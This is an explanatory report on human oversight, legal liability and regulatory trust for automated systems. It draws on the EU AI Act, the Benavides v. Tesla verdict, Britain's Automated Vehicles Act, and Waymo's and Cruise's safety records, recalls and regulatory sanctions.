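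According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment program in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

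Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and legislators chose to keep vehicles under that regime. Vehicles are listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that section. The European Commission's *Article 109* sets out that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components. It could copy Article 14's list of overseers' abilities into those rules or adapt it heavily. Until it does either, a carmaker has no duty under Article 14 to help drivers resist automation bias.

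### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

A rule requiring human oversight can do harm even if everyone complies with it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies, covering algorithms such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies demand, so the errors remain. Agencies and the public still take the overseer's presence as protection. Agencies can then adopt flawed programs that they would otherwise have had to defend, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

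Good evidence supports Green's claim about people, but the claim does not hold everywhere. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results support it where the program is more accurate than its overseer, but not where the overseer knows the task better. Radiologists also worked well with AI in the Swedish screening trial. The claim fits the decisions Green studied better than it fits reading X-rays. An official with a long list of cases has little time for each, and never learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended.

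His other premise, that the overseer's presence makes a flawed system acceptable, rests more on reasoning and example than on measurement. Nobody has shown how many agencies would have rejected a program if they could not have promised human review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial risk score at sentencing, but required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their own discretion. Courts do not always accept a nominal human decision-maker. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender who formally decides draws strongly on it.

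Whether a weak oversight rule helps depends on what the agency would have done without it. In an invented example, software that decides benefit claims wrongly refuses 100 people a year, and a human reviewer catches 30 of these errors, leaving 70. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the review prevents 30 wrongful refusals a year. If the agency would otherwise have kept its old procedure, which wrongly refused 50 people a year, the promise of review has led to 20 more wrongful refusals a year.

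Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act separately requires accuracy, robustness and risk management, and that Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. A person may also notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, and can hear appeals from people the system has treated wrongly. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors may be worth employing.

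Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. These requirements would answer most of his objection to human oversight without abolishing it. His argument is convincing against a rule that an agency can satisfy just by assigning someone to oversee the algorithm. It would be much weaker against Article 14 if regulators read "effectively" as requiring providers to measure what overseers catch.

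### The moral crumple zone

The human operator of an automated system may also take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the legal and moral blame for a failure, which protects the technology. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, poorly designed displays and controls had contributed to the operators' errors.

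The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, looks like another case. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone and only listening to the television programme streaming on her own phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation.

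Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. She could steer and brake, and would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road. The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes were closer to what Elish describes, because the system kept undoing their corrections. But Vasquez had no control over Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and switch off Volvo's emergency braking, both of which made her lapse more dangerous.

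The NTSB faulted Uber as well as Vasquez, and Uber had reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the criminal case best, because prosecutors could tie Vasquez to a specific act at a specific moment. At Uber, several people had made decisions over months, and it would have been hard to hold any one of them responsible in court.

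Her prosecution may have discouraged other test drivers from using their phones, though nobody has measured this. It cannot have caused Uber's safety changes, which the company made well before the grand jury charged her.

### The 2019 crash in Key Largo

Civil courts can divide blame more finely. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

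Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the remaining claims to go to trial, Fortune (2025) reported. The trial in *Benavides v. Tesla* was therefore about whether Tesla had designed the system badly and given inadequate warnings. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond to objects outside the car's lane. The jury did not have to find that anything had malfunctioned. In verification terms, the dispute was about whether Tesla had chosen the right specification.

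In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the injuries at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The result depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault for his own injuries would have recovered nothing. A carmaker can therefore owe a great deal for a bystander's death but nothing for a driver's, even if the same design contributed to both.

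Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). It asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and in November it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

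### Should a carmaker answer for misuse it could foresee?

Florida courts use two tests of a defective design. One asks whether the product was as safe as ordinary buyers would assume, both in its intended use and in any other use that the maker could reasonably foresee. The other asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. The plaintiffs said that the car should have had three features:

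- a limit on where Autopilot would work, which would have ruled out that road
- a camera to check whether the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

Tesla (2025) answered in its post-trial motion that the driver alone had caused the crash. McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, had neither read nor followed the warnings, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car sold in 2019 had all three features or could have avoided the crash at that speed. This argument matters because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible at the time of manufacture.

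The argument is most persuasive about the braking. Few drivers would expect a car to stop while they are pressing the accelerator. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal also argued that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and another car may then hit it from behind.

The argument is weaker against the other two features. General Motors' Super Cruise had offered both since 2017. That year, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla therefore had a working example of both features and a warning two years before the crash. According to Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court that sent the case to trial ruled that a jury could reasonably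 find that a system fails consumers' expectations if drivers can switch it on in conditions it was not designed for.

Causation is the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, he would have had to steer and might have left the phone on the floor, but he might also have reached for it anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do. The plaintiffs argue on appeal that the jury heard enough evidence that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla contends that it is entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacks sufficient evidence.

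Tesla and its critics disagree about who should pay for predictable lapses. Tesla and its supporters say that no car can be foolproof, that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that punishing manufacturers for those drivers' behaviour will lead to the withdrawal of features that protect everyone else. Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products. Both sides have a financial interest, since the lawyers earn money from such cases and the businesses pay for them.

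On the principle, the plaintiffs have the better argument, because experiments since the 1990s suggest that drivers will look away from the road when a car usually steers itself, and only the maker can change the design. But that does not settle whether Tesla's design caused this crash, or how much the company should pay.

The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of conduct comparable to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that a company that met industry standards and kept improving its warnings cannot fit that description. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla also argues that state law caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation. That cap would reduce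 the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If the court accepted Tesla's argument that the Constitution limits punitive damages to an amount equal to its share, the total would be about $85 million.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle the driver's legal liability before crashes happen. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

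This removes much of the moral crumple zone by statute. A 2018 Act also requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Injured people do not have to prove a design defect first, which the Benavides family had to do.

The car may issue a transition demand, a request to take over, and the user-in-charge loses this protection and becomes responsible again when the time allowed runs out. The Act requires that users can perceive the demand and have enough time to take control. Deciding how much time is enough requires research of the kind Bainbridge reviewed. Someone who has watched a film for an hour may need much longer than someone who has been looking at the road.

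McGee would have had no immunity under this Act, because Autopilot is driver assistance. Drivers of such cars remain responsible throughout, and the rules on marketing matter more for them. The Act lets ministers reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can drive itself. California reached a similar result for "Autopilot" only after a two-year case about one company's wording. The British rules could work faster, but whatever a car is called, drivers may still learn to look away because it drives well.

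Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government consulted on which marketing terms to restrict and collected evidence on the safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring forward permits for driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and to complete the rest of the system in the second half of 2027. The immunity and the full authorisation scheme therefore have no track record.

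### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive's position on misuse is closer to that of the Benavides plaintiffs than to Tesla's. A court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when it decides whether the product was defective. According to the Directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration. A manufacturer could still argue that McGee's speeding went well beyond such misuse.

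The Directive would also help an injured bystander. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the manufacturer cannot use the third party's role to reduce what it owes the victim, though it may be able to recover some of the money from them. Given the Florida jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million under this rule instead of a third of it. But the Directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for such injuries.

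Courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence, which matters when the company holds the crash data. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The second presumption could give Article 14 more force than its wording alone does. From August 2028, a patient injured by a new AI medical device might argue that the court should presume the device defective because its maker never made effective oversight possible.

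### What research on liability has found

No study has measured whether any of these rules reduces injuries from autonomous systems, and the closest evidence comes from older products. In a 1993 study of American manufacturing, Viscusi and Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when the costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. Both sides in the Benavides appeal could therefore be right about different levels of liability. The verdict equals about 0.25 per cent of Tesla's 2024 revenue, which is unlikely to stop the company developing driver assistance, but similar verdicts after dozens of crashes might.

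Research on small aircraft suggests that manufacturer liability can make users less careful, because they expect the manufacturer to share the cost of an accident. In 1994 the US Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14%, apparently because owners flew less, retired old aircraft and took more precautions.

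That finding applies only partly to driver assistance. The aircraft were decades old, so their makers could no longer redesign them, whereas Tesla can quickly change the software in its cars. Private pilots also know that they have to fly the aircraft, but drivers whose cars have steered themselves for months may not notice that their attention has slipped. If they don't notice, the threat of bearing the whole cost cannot correct the lapse.

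Article 14 may eventually provide better evidence. Because older systems are exempt, employers and banks will for some years use both covered and exempt programs for similar work. Researchers could plant known errors in both and count how many the overseers catch. After allowing for other improvements in the newer programs, they could compare the counts to see whether the duty had changed what overseers do.

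## Can a system with a good safety record lose the trust of regulators and the public?

A regulator may restrict an autonomous system even if it injures fewer people than human drivers do. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, although Waymo had published the strongest safety evidence of any driverless service. That evidence covers injuries on ordinary streets, but the state was worried about cars that had driven into roadworks.

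### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages for serious injuries, airbag deployments and all injuries.

| Crashes in which | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
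|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone was seriously injured or killed** | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| **An airbag opened in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| **Anyone was injured** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| **A pedestrian was injured** | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| **A cyclist was injured** | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the number of human injury crashes to account for the about 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

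Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, which was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rates were almost equal.

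IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on operators for the crash descriptions, which can be incomplete. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined reports from all operators. Among reports that named a police agency elsewhere, at least 46% did not mention the police in the description. Jang therefore used the coded parts of the reports to check who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

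Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes hurt someone. Empty cars do not explain IIHS's 68% figure, which is based on crashes both with and without injuries.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, which could easily be luck. At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three serious crashes over that distance include any fatal ones, so it probably had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have had, but chance could still explain the difference.

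The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service "safe". Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re made the comparison with Waymo, so it is not independent either.

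### What a crash rate leaves out

All these figures count collisions or claims, so they leave out a car that passes a stopped school bus while a child is crossing, unless it causes a crash. The same is true of a car that blocks a fire engine, as some did in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo also excludes from its comparison crashes in which nothing touched its own car, even if the car may have contributed, for example by making two other drivers swerve into each other. It has a fair reason, because police statistics leave out such vehicles too.

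A low average injury rate can also hide a fault that appears only in rare situations. In an invented example, a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and its cars meet a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles and drive into it half the time. That makes 20 intrusions a week. If one intrusion in 500 injures somebody, the fault adds 0.04 injury crashes a week to the 2.7 that the fleet would have at Waymo's current rate, an increase of 1.5%. That increase would be too small to notice, but road workers would see a car drive through their cones almost three times a day.

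### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid holding up buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on past the flashing lights. Both rules were sensible, as the rules at Warsaw had been, but the software wrongly put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of stopping for it.

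Waymo later traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after an incident in Georgia. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

By then the company was in dispute with the school district in Austin, Texas. In a letter that The Robot Report describes, the district recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses, one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, about eight hours a day. On 1 December, after a 20th citation, the district published videos of the incidents, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving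 school buses*. Waymo announced a recall four days later but refused to suspend the service, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction could not have prevented the agent's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

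In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Both statements may be true if the cars improved in the spring. But citations depend on someone recording the offence, and schools close for the summer. To show that its cars do better than people, Waymo would also have to publish how many stopped school buses they encountered.

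### Floods, roadworks and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain by keeping cars away from fast roads when and where floods were likely (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

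Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco. According to the official explanation quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway trips and, in June, recalled 3,871 cars.

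In November, after Waymo had made corrections and returned to the freeways, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every other market as well.

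Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covered closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other covered junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing the correction for the second recall on 6 November.

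| Problem | What failed | Why the injury comparison did not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing school buses** | Software gave priority to keeping out of the bus's way; in one case a remote agent gave a wrong answer | No collision |
| **Driving into flood water** | Software slowed the car but did not stop it | The car was empty |
| **Entering freeway roadworks** | Software did not recognise the closure, or put other hazards first | No collision, and the comparison excludes freeways |
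| **Passing police who were slowing traffic** | Cause not published | No reported collision, and the comparison excludes freeways |
| **Responding wrongly to an officer's directions** | Software could not cope when the officer was hidden | One collision hardly changes an average |

At least four of the five were technical failures, so officials were responding to real faults. But Waymo's headline measure would have been almost the same without these faults. Other people on the road expect more than a low rate of injury. A road worker expects traffic to stay outside the cones, and an officer expects it to stop at a raised hand. Neither can work safely if they have to rely on a car swerving at the last moment.

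California's response was narrower than its "imminent hazard" wording suggests. Waymo can still carry passengers on every other road where it has permission, and the DMV has told the company what evidence would get the restriction lifted. Cruise, Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, fared much worse.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In September 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had mileage only for Waymo.

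On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact and tried to pull over, which is often appropriate after a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting federal, state and city officials. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had intended officials to learn of it from the video, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise told reporters about the hit-and-run driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging, which its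 first written report to NHTSA also left out.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video ten days earlier. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

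In November the company recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the service would need.

The car had a fault, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at once. The federal penalties are clearer evidence that trust also depended on candour, because they were for what Cruise reported, not for how its car drove. Cruise had a software correction within weeks, but that could not restore confidence in its reports. Regulators get most of their information about a fleet from such reports. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, officials have reason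 to doubt its accounts of other crashes and its safety statistics.

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators, so a company can lose a regulator's trust without planning to mislead it. In Waymo's milder dispute in Austin, an assurance that turned out to be wrong also added to the damage.

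### What the public and the emergency services think

The best-documented survey dates from November 2021, when the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults whether widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be good or bad for society. Of these, 44% thought it a bad idea, 26% thought it a good idea, and most of the rest were unsure. The survey also found that 63% would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the chance. In early 2025 AAA, the American motoring organisation, surveyed a national sample of drivers and found that 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year before. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

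The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in December 2025 that 33% of California voters had a favourable impression of autonomous vehicles, and that nearly 80% wanted a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The article does not name the pollster or give the sample or question wording, and the second question was not about taxis. All these surveys predate the recalls of 2026, so they cannot show their effect.

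Public attitudes to a system can also differ from how much people use it. By the spring of 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, but other residents may judge it by the crashes they see. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. If a company drives four times as far and crashes 25% less often per mile, residents see three times as many crashes. Single events matter too. After Waymo cars killed pets in San Francisco, a city supervisor called for residents to vote on whether the cars could operate there, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

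Fire and police services have complained mainly about obstruction. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said driverless cars were not ready for prime time. Her department had recorded 55 cases that year of them interfering with its work, for example by entering emergency scenes or blocking fire engines. The city's police union told the state that officers were losing time dealing with the cars. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California law now lets officers report such offences to the DMV. These complaints come from places with many driverless cars and do not show how often services elsewhere have trouble.

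Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants officials to judge the cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for assessing crash rates, but the Austin videos recorded a real defect that the injury data had not revealed.

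### Does restricting a safer system cost lives?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, allowing them earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. These results come from a model, but some real figures are now available from Waymo's record.

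In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At Waymo's latest crash rates, suspending a fleet of that size for 30 days would add three or four such crashes if average human drivers replaced every mile. But some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. The suspension would add crashes only if human drivers replaced a share of the miles larger than Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate.

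| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Share of miles at which a suspension starts to add crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious or fatal injury, Waymo's data** | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5% |
| **Any injury, Waymo's data** | 3.77 | 0.67 | 18% |
| **Police-reportable, IIHS** | 4.06 | 1.28 | 32% |
| **Police-reportable in San Francisco, IIHS** | 2.40 | 1.56 | 65% |

The argument holds easily for serious injuries, even if most passengers find another way to travel or the replacement drivers are much safer than average. It is weaker for ordinary crashes in San Francisco. A claim about deaths requires either data from more miles of driving or the assumption that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, which is plausible but unproven.

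The argument does not yet work against California's freeway ban, because neither Waymo's comparison nor IIHS's covers freeways, where human drivers usually have fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Waymo's supporters would need its freeway crash rate, the human rate on the same roads, and an estimate of how many trips people would drive themselves rather than ride in a Waymo on slower streets. They would also need to account for the chance that a car kills a road worker.

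The request from Austin's schools to stop the cars during school travel hours was harder to judge. Suppose the pause had moved 100,000 miles a week (an invented figure) from Waymo to human drivers. On Waymo's figures for Austin, that would have added one injury crash about every four weeks and one serious crash about every 59 weeks. The cars were passing about 1.5 stopped school buses a week, so the pause would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if at least one pass in about 90 would have seriously injured a child.

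No one had been hurt when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, but the 25 passes that the Austin and Atlanta schools recorded are too few to rule out an injury risk as high as one in nine per pass. The real risk was probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for a child. On injuries alone, Waymo probably had the better case for refusing to suspend service during school bus hours. It could still have offered to keep its cars off the streets where buses stop at those hours. That would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers than a full suspension, and parents would not have had to trust the cars to brake for their children.

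## Can verification be extended to cover people and organisations?

Waymo's injury comparison and Boeing's simulator tests each left out part of the setting where the machine would operate. Engineers have proposed several ways to include it: hazard analyses that cover drivers and managers, standards that address misuse, mathematical models of users, designs that keep people attentive, and monitoring after release. Researchers have tested alerts and prompts in experiments, but the evidence for the analyses and standards comes mostly from the experience of people who developed or use them.

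### Hazard analysis of the car, the driver and the maker

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can occur even if every component works, whereas many older methods start with a component and examine the effects of its failure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing. The computer received a false touchdown signal and switched off the thrusters in mid-air, causing the craft to crash.

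The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which can be illustrated with an imaginary car that has driver assistance. In step one, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths and injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the car moves at speed while nobody is steering. Analysts also decide where the system ends. A boundary around the car alone would leave out the maker's advertising and software updates, so in this example the boundary includes the driver and the maker.

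In step two, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. The software steers and brakes, and receives pictures from the cameras. The driver controls the software through the wheel, pedals and switches, and learns what it is doing from the dashboard and the feel of the car. The manufacturer influences both the software and the driver through updates, alerts and the manual, and learns about problems from crash data and complaints.

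In step three, they take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities.

| How an action can be unsafe | The driver steers | The maker warns owners about a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Not taken when needed** | Lane-keeping has switched off, but the driver leaves the wheel alone | The maker learns that low sun blinds the cameras and tells nobody |
| **Taken when it does harm** | The driver pulls against a correct swerve | The maker sends so many warnings that owners stop reading them |
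| **Too early, too late or in the wrong order** | The driver reacts after the car has left its lane | The warning comes a year after the first crash |
| **Stopped too soon or continued too long** | The driver lets go before lane-keeping has resumed | The warning appears once, and the car's next owner never sees it |

In step four, they look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. The driver may leave the wheel alone because cruise control is still holding the speed, so the whole system seems to be on. The sound that marks the change may be too quiet, or identical to another sound. The maker may wrongly think that drivers are attentive because they keep passing its attention test. Each explanation leads to a requirement, such as a distinct alarm when lane-keeping stops, or a check of whether drivers who pass the test are watching the road. Analysts applying this step to the 737 MAX would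 have asked what else pilots would see and hear when they needed to stop MCAS.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had broken. They developed the method, however, and a longer list of possible causes does not prove that fewer people get hurt. The quality of the list also depends on who compiles it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes step three as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for step four, partly to keep new practitioners from getting stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

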